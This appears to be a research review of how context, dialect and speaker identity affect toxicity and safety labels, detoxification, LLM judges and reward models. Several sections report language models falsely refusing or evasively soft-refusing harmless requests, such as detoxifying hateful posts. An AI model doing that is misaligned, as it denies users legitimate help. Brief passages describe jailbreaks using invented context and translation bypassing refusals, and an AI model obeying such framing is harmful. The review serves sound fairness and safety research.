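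On Reddit, the overall rise was small, but many individual labels changed in both directions. Yu and colleagues had annotators label comments as hate, neutral or counter-speech, which challenges someone else's hate. About 38% of the labels differed between annotators who saw a comment alone and those who also saw the previous one. Of the comments labelled hateful with the previous one shown, 34.2% had been labelled neutral alone. Of those labelled counter-speech with the previous one shown, 18.7% had been labelled hateful alone. One example is "You're a sick person", a reply to a crude sexual insult. The paper's discussion reverses the direction of these changes, but that doesn't fit its totals. The researchers searched for conversations containing hate words and used different annotators in each condition, so 38% is far too high an estimate for ordinary conversation.

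The direction therefore seems to depend on which ambiguous texts a sample contains. Context shows that friendly swearing and rebuttals are not toxic. It also shows that some harmless-sounding replies are toxic, such as "A brick is more effective" in response to a comment about hitting a woman with a chair.

### Whether context makes labels better

Context can change a label without improving it. Ljubešić and colleagues used agreement between annotators to measure quality. Ten experienced annotators worked both with and without context, but nobody labelled the same comment twice. Median alpha was 0.62 with context and 0.58 without, and eight of the ten agreed more with the other annotators when they had context. The gain was larger for replies (from 0.55 to 0.60) than for comments that started a discussion (from 0.61 to 0.62).

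Context mattered most for threats. In 62 cases, annotators labeled a comment "violent" with context and "acceptable" without it, while the reverse happened in only 23. One comment, posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress, read "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb." Annotators called it violent when they had the video as context, but accepted it without the video because they didn't know which room the writer meant.

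But agreement could also rise because annotators react the same way to the surrounding discussion. The comment "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" appeared in an aggressive discussion on a right-wing populist channel, and both annotators who saw the discussion called the comment violent. Without the discussion, one of two annotators did. Perhaps the discussion revealed what the writer meant, or perhaps the annotators blamed the writer for other people's comments. A higher alpha is consistent with either explanation.

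*CASE-Bench* found that context also has a significant effect on how people judge the safety of requests to chatbots, which covers much more than toxicity. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination.

### A tweet's dialect and its author's likely race

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested how information about the speaker affects labels. They had found that annotators of a widely used dataset were more likely to call a tweet offensive if its words suggested African American English (AAE) (correlation 0.42). Some of those words are insults in one community and ordinary speech in another.

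The researchers took 1,351 tweets from two datasets and collected five judgements of each tweet under three conditions, with different workers in each condition. A control group received no information about the author. A second group saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group had to consider the author's likely race directly. Everyone said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether anyone could find it offensive, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes". The table gives the "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

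| Information about the author | Could offend someone | Offends the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The average rating for "could offend someone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups that were given information, with "maybe" counted as 0.5. Only information about race had a significant effect on whether workers said they were offended themselves.

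One explanation is that workers understood the tweets better. Another, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge, is that the workers, three quarters of whom were White, didn't want to seem prejudiced. If so, some may have excused tweets that were abusive. Asking AAE speakers to judge the same tweets would help to tell the two explanations apart, though the results might not be conclusive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study, found no significant difference between Black and White annotators in how offensive they considered AAE tweets.

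### Writing context into the label

Even when annotators see the context, their label may not record how it affected their judgment. A comment that seems toxic alone but not in its thread gets the same "not toxic" label as one that seems harmless even without context. Additional questions can record the reason for a label. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), for example, annotators read a news article and then decided whether a comment on it was hateful. If they decided it was, they also recorded whether it called for action.

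Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, separates aggressive words from the direction of intent. Direction is 1 if the text openly targets someone else and 0 otherwise. Aggression is 0 for none, 1 for mild and 2 for intense. The toxicity label then follows from a rule:

toxic if direction = 1 and aggression ≥ 1.

In one tweet, the writer swears after accidentally committing to something and adds "Curiosity killed the Cat(hy)". Aggression is 1 because the tweet contains a swearword, but direction is 0 because it attacks nobody, so the tweet is not toxic. Under the same rule, an AAE tweet that uses two words from Hou's list of aggressive terms without attacking anyone is also not toxic.

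Two annotators who used these criteria on 400 tweets reached a kappa of 0.75 for toxicity, compared with 0.52 for two who simply decided whether a tweet was toxic or offensive. The criteria may not explain the whole difference, because both people who used them were linguistics students trained in the scheme, while the other pair was a marketing student and a linguistics student.

The rule still doesn't account for who is speaking. Sap and colleagues cite a friendly AAE greeting that contains a reclaimed racial term. It addresses someone and uses a listed word, so an annotator who applied the criteria literally might call it toxic. Conversely, Hou's guidelines would miss many sarcastic insults because they give direction a 0 when a text targets people only by implication.

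### Structured reasoning in ToxiREX

In June 2026, *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) introduced a much more detailed scheme. Its comments come from Reddit threads about 15 major events, such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine, in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch. Each of just under 3,000 test comments was labelled by three people who could see the thread. GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 more for training.

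The first questions sort out comments that need no further analysis. Annotators then write down the main toxic implication and break it into parts. For response B, the answers might be:

| Field | Answer for response B |
|---|---|
| Potentially toxic | Yes |
| Argues against the previous comment | No |
| Toxic only because of rude words | No |
| Implication in the annotator's words | People from this country are mean with money |
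| Subject | A group: people from this country |
| Content | Negative behaviour |
| Sarcasm | No |
| Stereotype | Yes |
| Attitudes | The author seems to believe it; an expert would not |
| Words that carry the content | "never pay their share" |

The scheme labels a claim separately from people's attitudes to it. Someone can quote the stereotype to rebut it, without believing it, and the annotator can also mark the reply as an argument against the previous comment. In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainian refugees in Poland think they may join a protest there. Another replies with a hypothetical about witnessing a rape in someone's house. The annotators took the question to imply that the refugees were behaving badly, so they marked the reply as counter-speech even though it contains the more shocking words.

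This detail makes it harder for annotators to agree. Across the six languages, average kappa was 0.42 for whether a comment was potentially toxic, 0.24 for the type of content and 0.03 for whether the implication was a stereotype. Agreement was low partly because annotators could choose different implications of the same comment and both be right.

Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments on which three annotators had agreed about the first four questions. All three gave the same complete description of the implication for only 4% of the comments. Agreement rose to 43% after they corrected errors and accepted descriptions compatible with their own. The researchers attribute most of the remaining differences to reasonable alternative readings. That is plausible, but the annotators were judging their own disagreements.

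GPT-4o's description matched at least one annotator's, exactly or with a small difference, for 23 of the 47 comments. It found no toxic implication in 14 comments and described a different implication for the other 10. It did better at deciding whether a comment was potentially toxic, with an average F1 of 0.77. XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels, scored 0.67. These results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do. But GPT-4o also selected the threads, keeping the roughly 10% it classified as toxic. If it missed all the toxicity in a thread, that thread is in neither the training data nor the test.

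### When context is long, missing or wrong

Reading a conversation takes time, and annotators may skip it. Yu and colleagues made workers wait a few seconds before they could see the reply, to encourage them to read the previous comment first. Schouten and colleagues divided discussions into threads of 4 to 10 comments because annotators couldn't be expected to read dozens for each label. But Ljubešić and colleagues say labelling costs about the same with or without context. Their annotators labelled whole discussions in order, so each comment they read also served as context for the next. A developer who wants labels for scattered comments doesn't get this benefit, because annotators have to read separate context for each one.

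Some datasets have no context to show annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that the creators of one well-known collection told annotators to think about the context in which a tweet might appear. This risks making the labels more subjective, because one annotator may imagine a joke between friends and another a threat from a stranger.

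Annotators can also have context that the finished system lacks. If "You're a sick person" is hateful in four threads out of ten, a detector without access to the thread can at best learn to score it 0.4. A developer therefore has to decide what context the system will have before choosing what to show annotators.

An author's identity is even harder to provide. Sap and colleagues inferred dialect from a tweet's words, using a model built on tweet locations and census data. Among people who had reported their race, the model's AAE score had a correlation of only 0.21 with being African American. Many African Americans don't write in AAE online, and some people who do are not African American, so telling annotators an author's likely race can replace one assumption about the author with another.

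Users can state their identity, but a chatbot can't check it. Someone who wants a joke with an anti-gay slur can claim to be gay. Rauh and colleagues point out that a model is never an in-group speaker. An annotator can therefore accept a reclaimed word in a user's message without accepting it when the chatbot uses it.

### Harm to self and harm to others

Annotators often have to judge how a text would affect someone else. In Sap's control group, workers said an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers, but said it offended them personally in only 26.9%. Neither answer is wrong, but annotators who are asked only whether a text is "offensive" must each decide which of the two to give.

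In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate about 50 AI-generated images each. Participants rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
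| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than its own members did. These expectations can't all be accurate if "others" means the average person, because no group's average rating of harm to itself was above 1.09, while four of the five groups rated harm to others at 1.12 or more. Either people overestimate how much harm others see, or they picture someone unusually sensitive when they answer.

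The gap also varied, from 0.14 among Black annotators to 0.39 among Latinx annotators. A developer who asked only about harm to others would see much smaller differences between these groups than one who asked only about harm to self. The same may not hold for text, but developers labeling text also have to choose which question to ask. Asking annotators about themselves avoids guesses about other people, provided the developer can find annotators like the eventual readers. For a chatbot's response, those readers are usually unknown when the annotator labels it.

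## How context labels change flagging and refusal

Detectors trained on labels made without context often flag harmless text in African American English (AAE), and developers who use these detectors to make a language model less toxic can pass the error on to the model. Two studies from 2021 measured the resulting harm.

### What detoxified models lost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text. They then trained other versions after removing every document that Perspective scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also filtered the finished model's output with a second detector.

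The researchers gave each model toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. For 87% of the openings, the original model produced at least one continuation that Perspective classified as toxic. Strict filtering of the training text cut this to 41%, and filtering the output as well cut it to 8%.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per model. They agreed that detoxification had made the models less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they rated as harmless most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75. When a model stops producing real insults, mistakes make up a larger share of what the detector flags. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

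Perspective also misclassified continuations of AAE tweets. After strict filtering, it flagged toxic continuations for 22% of AAE tweets and 14% of tweets in White-aligned English, the comparison dialect. Human raters found no clear difference between the two.

The strict filter made the model worse at predicting text by and about some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the loss per token, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. The loss rose more for AAE tweets than for tweets in White-aligned English, and more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors. Before filtering, the losses for female and male actors were almost identical, at 3.414 and 3.412.

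A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a filter is fair, though. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token for a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of texts that mention a female actor, so that ε is 0.01. Mentions of female actors would almost disappear from the model's output, but the loss on a 50-token text would rise by at most 0.09, about half the rise that the strict training filter caused on the least toxic web text.

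*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods, all based on Jigsaw's labelled news comments, on GPT-2 Medium. One of them, PPLM, shifts the model's hidden state away from toxicity during generation. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim".

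The researchers also compared AAE tweets with equivalents in White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. With GeDi, another detoxification method, the ratio rose to almost 400 at an extreme strength setting. The gap also widened as the researchers strengthened the other methods. Crowdworkers found that every detoxified model tended to change the subject when the opening was in AAE.

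Xu and colleagues trace these failures to two problems in the data. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE mistake it for abuse, which context might prevent. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" often appear in comments that annotators correctly label toxic. Better labels alone wouldn't fix this second problem, because a detector could still learn that these words predict toxicity unless the dataset also contained many harmless uses.

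The researchers had also dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators called toxic, probably the ones where context matters most. Neither study retrained its models on labels collected with context, so it is unclear how much of the damage such labels would have prevented.

Models still favour standard English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). In one example, five of six models preferred to continue an AAE tweet with "I'm going to stay in my room" instead of "Imma stay in my room". Toxicity labels may contribute to this, but so may the scarcity of AAE in training text. AAE made up 0.07% of the documents in the web text that Welbl's team used.

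### Refusing to clean up hate speech

A chatbot can also suppress harmless uses of language by refusing a request. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify hateful or offensive posts while keeping their meaning. The request makes its harmless purpose clear, so a refusal is a false refusal. The researchers also counted responses that detoxified the post but added moral advice, like the lecture in response C.

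Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. To find out which posts the models refused most, Im and colleagues calculated

R = (group's share of refused posts) / (group's share of all posts).

A ratio above 1 means posts about a group are overrepresented among the refusals. If each post belonged to only one category, multiplying R by the overall refusal rate would give that category's refusal rate. The last column of the table shows the result for an overall rate of 10%.

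| Category | R | Refusal rate if the overall rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 16.3% |
| Religion | 1.49 | 14.9% |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 13.6% |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 8.1% |

These rates are only a rough guide, because a post could belong to several categories and the ratios are averages across models and datasets. They also don't adjust for how toxic the posts were. The models tended to refuse posts with higher toxicity scores, so posts about nationality may have drawn more refusals partly because they were more abusive. Swearwords seemed to matter less, since about 20% of the refused posts from HateXplain contained one, close to the 18% in the dataset as a whole.

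The researchers then translated the HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them and translated the results back. False refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The request had the same purpose, so most of the original refusals must have depended on the language of the post. This fix is risky, however. The researchers suspect that models are less sensitive to harmful content in Chinese, and if so, translation could also bypass justified refusals.

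Adding context can make a model less helpful. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted soft refusals, in which a model evades a request without openly declining it. Google's Gemma-3 did this for 28.6% of prompts when users said they were Black and 20.0% when they said they were White. The rate was 5.3% when prompts used AAE without stating an identity, and 4.3% in a comparison group with neither AAE nor a stated identity. Most of the increase therefore came from mentioning any race, but users who said they were Black still got more evasions. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, information about an author's likely race made human annotators more lenient.

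*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models also refused more often when the prompt didn't force them to answer. With that kind of prompt, Llama-2-13B refused 74% of the time on a task about offensiveness.

### Recording the user's intent

One way to reduce such mistakes is to have annotators write down what a user is trying to achieve. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, did this for AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 difficult prompts from an existing safety collection. They chose prompts that a group of detectors had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. They divided the prompts among six students, with some overlap, and hid the original labels. For each prompt, a student described the user's intent in a sentence and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful.

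One prompt asked for a comedy sketch about refugees, supposedly for a study of humour. The annotator described the intent as getting a script for the sketch and labelled the prompt "uncertain harmful". Another prompt contained an elaborate story about a sharpshooter in a ruined world, but the user only wanted tips for a video game, so the annotator marked it completely safe.

The new labels differed from the originals for 27.5% of prompts: 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The annotators, the instructions and the scale had also changed, so these differences should not all be credited to thinking about intent. The new annotators also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that more than one of them had labelled. If about half the prompts were harmful, two annotators would disagree on roughly 22% of prompts, not much less than the 27.5% that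 changed.

A better test is whether the new annotations improve a detector. Ferrao and colleagues had a large model write reasoning that led to the correct label, then trained a smaller detector to produce the same reasoning and label. They kept both models and the training method fixed and varied only the annotations.

| Annotations used for training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.800 |
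| New human labels | 0.811 |
| New human labels and descriptions of intent | 0.822 |

Half of the improvement came from relabelling and half from the descriptions. Each gain is about the size of the margin of error the researchers report for similar detectors.

A separate experiment used reinforcement learning to train a detector, which got no reward for a wrong label. Average F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.836 when the detector was also rewarded for matching a human annotator's description of the intent behind the prompt. The gains were largest on real conversations with chatbots and on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. F1 fell on two of the five benchmarks. This training fixed some errors in which a simpler detector had correctly described a harmless goal but still flagged the prompt, apparently because of a word in it.

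The annotators inferred intent from the prompt alone, so their descriptions add no information about the speaker or the conversation, only an interpretation that a plain label leaves out. That interpretation seems to help a detector that reads requests, but a chatbot also has to decide what to write. If it recognised that a user wanted a light-hearted joke about new neighbours, it would have a reason to avoid the lecture (C), but not to choose the harmless joke (D) over the polite stereotype (B), because both B and D try to do what the user asked. Ferrao and colleagues tested only detectors of harmful prompts, and the harms included fraud and weapons as well as hateful language.

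### When model judges ignore context

Developers increasingly use models to label text, so it matters whether the labels change when context calls for it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One experiment used 194 English prompts containing slang or mentions of events from after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to know. The researchers added short explanations of these words or events to the prompts.

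The explanations raised average F1 by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations did little harm. But explanations of regional terms did not consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The researchers think this is because the models already knew most of the terms.

The models responded much less to changes in the rules. One altered policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts under these policies, when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy barely changed their accuracy under the standard rules, so they had probably been relying on what they learned in training.

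Alloula and colleagues explain both results by the strength of a model's priors, meaning its beliefs from training. An explanation can change how a model reads a new slang word because its prior about the word is weak, but a sentence in the prompt does little to shift its strong prior about whether sexual content or self-harm is safe. Most models could follow an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, which suggests they understood the instructions. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often.

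In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label texts from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity or hate speech. Giving a model the dataset's definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts, extra instructions corrected just 34.8% of the models' original errors, and 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence.

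The models responded to definitions, but often by becoming stricter or more lenient overall. When Casanova and colleagues gave them a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of texts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition of toxicity in gaming, it was 13 points too high. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so users could not tell from it that the definition was wrong.

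A model that is easy to steer can also change correct answers to wrong ones. With one of the narrow definitions, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its errors but got 21.0% of its previously correct labels wrong. At its usual accuracy of 78%, that would correct about 16 labels in every 100 and make about 16 others wrong.

These two studies changed definitions and policies and explained words, but they didn't test whether a judge can use an earlier message or information about the speaker. They still give developers good reason to check before replacing human context labels with model labels, because a conversation supplied to a model may not affect its label.

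Overall agreement with people's labels is a poor check of whether a model uses context. In Pavlopoulos and colleagues' small Wikipedia sample, context changed about 5% of labels. If people's labels were otherwise consistent, a model that ignored the conversation could match about 95% of them while getting every context-dependent case wrong. Developers would learn more by having people and the model label the same texts with and without context, then checking whether the same labels change. They can't assume a larger model will do better, since Casanova's team found that larger models weren't reliably easier to correct.

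### Training a model to use stated context

Text generators have similar trouble using context in a prompt. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave models a description of the user and found that none adequately adapted its safety standard to that user. Developers can instead train a model to make this adjustment.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow safety rules written in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. One set of rules, for a games company, allows slurs and fight scenes but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher for Arab and Islamic regions, prohibits alcohol. The researchers paired each training request with several sets of rules, some that permitted the content and some that didn't.

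Models then generated responses and identified the risks in them. The researchers gave each response an error score: a small penalty, α, for each permitted risk, a medium one, γ, for failing to answer, and a large one, β, for each forbidden risk. If stereotypes were one of the risks, the neighbour responses would score as follows:

| Response | Stereotypes forbidden | Stereotypes permitted |
|---|---|---|
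| B: polite stereotype | β | α |
| C: refusal with a lecture | γ | γ |
| D: harmless joke | 0 | 0 |

Because α < γ < β, C ranks above B under the strict rules and below it under the permissive ones. D ranks first under both. Each training example includes the rules, so the model can learn that the same response is better in one setting and worse in another. An ordinary comparison dataset would contain two contradictory rankings of B and C, with nothing to explain the difference.

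Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the better responses and then used DPO on the pairs. The table shows results for rules built from the kinds of risk covered in training. The rest are refusals and other unhelpful answers. Some of the refusals were correct because the test included forbidden requests.

| Method | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but breaks the rules |
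|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, no extra training | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Rules and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Training on better responses only | 47.5% | 17.2% |
| Training on better responses, then DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% |

Imitation made the model more helpful but also much more likely to break the rules, and DPO removed most of those violations. When the rules involved kinds of risk that the researchers had left out of training, 42.8% of responses were helpful and within the rules, and 8.0% were helpful but broke them.

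GPT-4o judged these responses, which is a weakness if model judges apply their own standard of safety instead of the rules they are given. However, people also evaluated responses to 200 hand-written requests under five realistic sets of rules. They found 77.0% of the trained model's responses helpful and within the rules, compared with 64.5% for a model that had only the rules and examples in its prompt. The trained model broke the rules in 8.0% of responses, compared with 23.5% for the prompted model.

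This is good evidence that a generator can learn to change its answer based on stated context. It is weaker evidence for human context labels, because models did most of the labelling and the context was a list of permitted content. The method doesn't teach a chatbot to recognise a reclaimed slur or a joke between friends.

More recent work focuses on false refusals. *FalseReject* (2025) provides training examples with written reasoning that distinguishes safe contexts from unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) studies pairs of requests that share a topic and differ only in intent, because training a model to refuse the harmful request can make it refuse the harmless one too.

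### Context that users invent

A model trained to respect context might also act on false context, such as a claim that a racist joke is for a novel. Many jailbreaks work this way. In AIMS, annotators judged 18.7% of the adversarial prompts harmful despite an original label of "safe", compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. Evidently, false context can mislead both chatbots and the systems that produce safety labels.

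*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's safety behaviour should stay the same when the intent is the same, however a user words or frames the request. In principle this is compatible with context labels, since a real novelist and someone pretending to be one have different intents. But a model can't always tell them apart from the text. If it believes both, some people will exploit this, but if it doubts both, it will refuse harmless requests.

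Zhang and colleagues propose controlling who may supply the context. Only authorised people, such as safety experts at the games company, can write or change the rules, and the model's provider reviews them before use. This should work well for facts about an application, which a provider can check, but it doesn't help with a user's identity or their relationship with the person addressed.

OpenAI has moved towards judging the output instead of the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe responses according to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that redirect the user to a safe alternative. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful.

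This approach suits the request to detoxify hate speech, because a successful rewrite is harmless whatever the user's motive. It would also favour D for the neighbour request, without the chatbot having to work out why the user wants a joke. It helps less when the response itself must contain offensive language. "Your kind isn't welcome on this street" is the same output whether it goes into a novel or a message to a customer, so a judge still needs to know where the text will appear.

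## Bias that shows only across many responses

Some bias shows only across many responses, such as when a thousand stories about engineers include no women. An annotator who judges each response by itself can't find this bias, even if they know exactly where the response will appear. Rauh and colleagues call this a distributional harm, and they call a harm that a single output can cause an instance harm.

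Rules for single responses deal mainly with instance harms, which can be seen in one response. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's researchers note that their chatbot Sparrow could obey a rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. They also found that reinforcement learning can amplify this kind of bias.

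### A gap that no single letter contains

Suppose a chatbot writes reference letters and calls 30% of the men leaders but only 20% of the women. A letter that doesn't call Maria a leader is unremarkable, because most of the men's letters don't use the word either. Only a count can reveal the difference, and the count has to be large. With n letters for each group, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

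SE = √( 0.3 × 0.7 / n + 0.2 × 0.8 / n ).

| Letters for each group | Standard error | 10-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6 points | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 1.6 |
| 300 | 3.5 points | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 5.2 |

Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. In 20 letters for each group, a reader will find about six male leaders and four female ones, a difference that luck could easily produce or reverse. With 300 letters for each group, the probability of detecting the gap is about 80%.

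Annotators who rank responses compare two letters for Mark, or two letters for Maria, but never a letter for Mark with one for Maria. Ratings and spans also describe one letter at a time, so they show differences between groups only if someone later sorts the results by group. Training separate models on ratings from men and women doesn't help, because this changes who judges the text rather than whom it describes.

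Annotators can even create a gap without noticing. Suppose every letter calls its subject either a leader or a team player, and the original model writes "leader" in 25% of letters for both Mark and Maria. Annotators prefer the "leader" letter 60% of the time for Mark and 50% of the time for Maria. Each choice looks like a matter of taste. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal result of DPO is

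new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) for Mark,

while Maria's odds stay the same. If β is 1, the trained model calls Mark a leader in 33% of letters. If β is 0.1, which lets the model move much further from its starting point, the figure is 95%. Real training falls short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a slight lean in the comparisons can become a large one in the model. It also helps explain why InstructGPT showed no progress on its tests of gender bias.

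### Pairs judged side by side and ratings compared by group

Developers can make the missing comparison with counterfactual pairs. They send the chatbot the same CV twice, once with the name Mark and once with Maria, and collect both letters. Annotators can then judge side by side whether the differences between the letters follow a stereotype. They can also rate each letter for leadership with names and pronouns hidden, and the researchers then compare the average ratings for the two names.

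Blind ratings help keep annotators' stereotypes out of the scores, but they measure only the qualities someone thought to ask about. A side-by-side judgement can catch unexpected differences. For example, the chatbot might tell the harmless joke (D) about neighbours from one country and give the lecture (C) when the neighbours come from another. Neither response is toxic, and an annotator who saw only one would have no reason to suspect unequal treatment.

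One such pair proves little, because a chatbot can also give the same user different answers to the same question. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, dealt with this in a study of OpenAI's models. They took opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses for users with different names. A language model then compared the responses and looked for harmful stereotypes. The researchers subtracted the cases that went the other way:

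net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs.

If a model advises John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse in 6% of pairs, and does the reverse in 5%, the net rate is 1%.

The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for random English prompts and higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rating was above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. Across four models, this bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before.

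Reinforcement learning can reduce bias between groups, but part of the drop may come from better answers in general. Before this training, GPT-4o mini responded to the message "What is 44:4" with a remark about infants when the user was called Melissa and one about chromosomes when the user was called Anthony. Afterwards, it told both that the answer was 11. Stereotypes have much more room to appear in a story or a reference letter than in a reply to a question with one correct answer.

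People's judgements closely matched the model's for gender but less closely for race, so the gender results are more reliable. Changing only the name also leaves out other differences between users, such as how they write.

### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) changed the dialect instead of the name. They started with 1,843 examples from RewardBench, almost all in what they call White Mainstream English. They converted the prompts and responses into African American Language, their term for AAE, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

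All 17 reward models tested were worse at choosing the better response in the AAE version. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the iPhone example, one model correctly preferred a refusal in the mainstream English version but, in the AAE version, preferred a response that gave out a PIN.

The reward models also scored the AAE versions of responses lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large difference. This result did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people. On these, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. The human texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, an unusual input for a reward model. However, AAE-speaking students had rated text produced by the spelling rules at only 3.01 out of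 5 for naturalness, so awkward writing may explain some of the lower scores for the converted responses.

Mire and colleagues then tested whether reward models score a response higher when it is in the user's own dialect. All 17 models scored the mainstream English response higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations after an AAE prompt and by 0.39 to 0.96 after a mainstream one, so the user's dialect evidently made little difference. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in. However, this test also relied on converted text.

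This preference can affect training because both responses answer the same prompt. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average reward between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it examined. Such a gap need not change the trained model if the groups' texts answer different prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the ideal model.

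### Dialect prejudice after human feedback

Language models also associate AAE with particular character traits. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models with a method they call matched guise probing. They inserted texts in AAE and in Standardized American English into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective. One AAE text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

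The models associated African American English (AAE) with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, most of them gave much more flattering answers. GPT-4's five strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", while its five strongest associations with AAE were all negative, including "ignorant" and "aggressive".

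The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions, though the gap shows only when many verdicts are compared. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that the models convicted a defendant in 68.7% of cases when the only evidence was a text in AAE, compared with 62.1% when it was in mainstream English. For defendants found guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% of cases with mainstream English texts.

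The researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Associations | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With African Americans, named directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| With texts in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large and the second is not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between what models express openly and what they covertly associate with AAE. That is correct, but the gap widened because the open stereotypes improved, not because the covert ones got worse. The comparison is also not a controlled experiment, since the two models differed in more than feedback.

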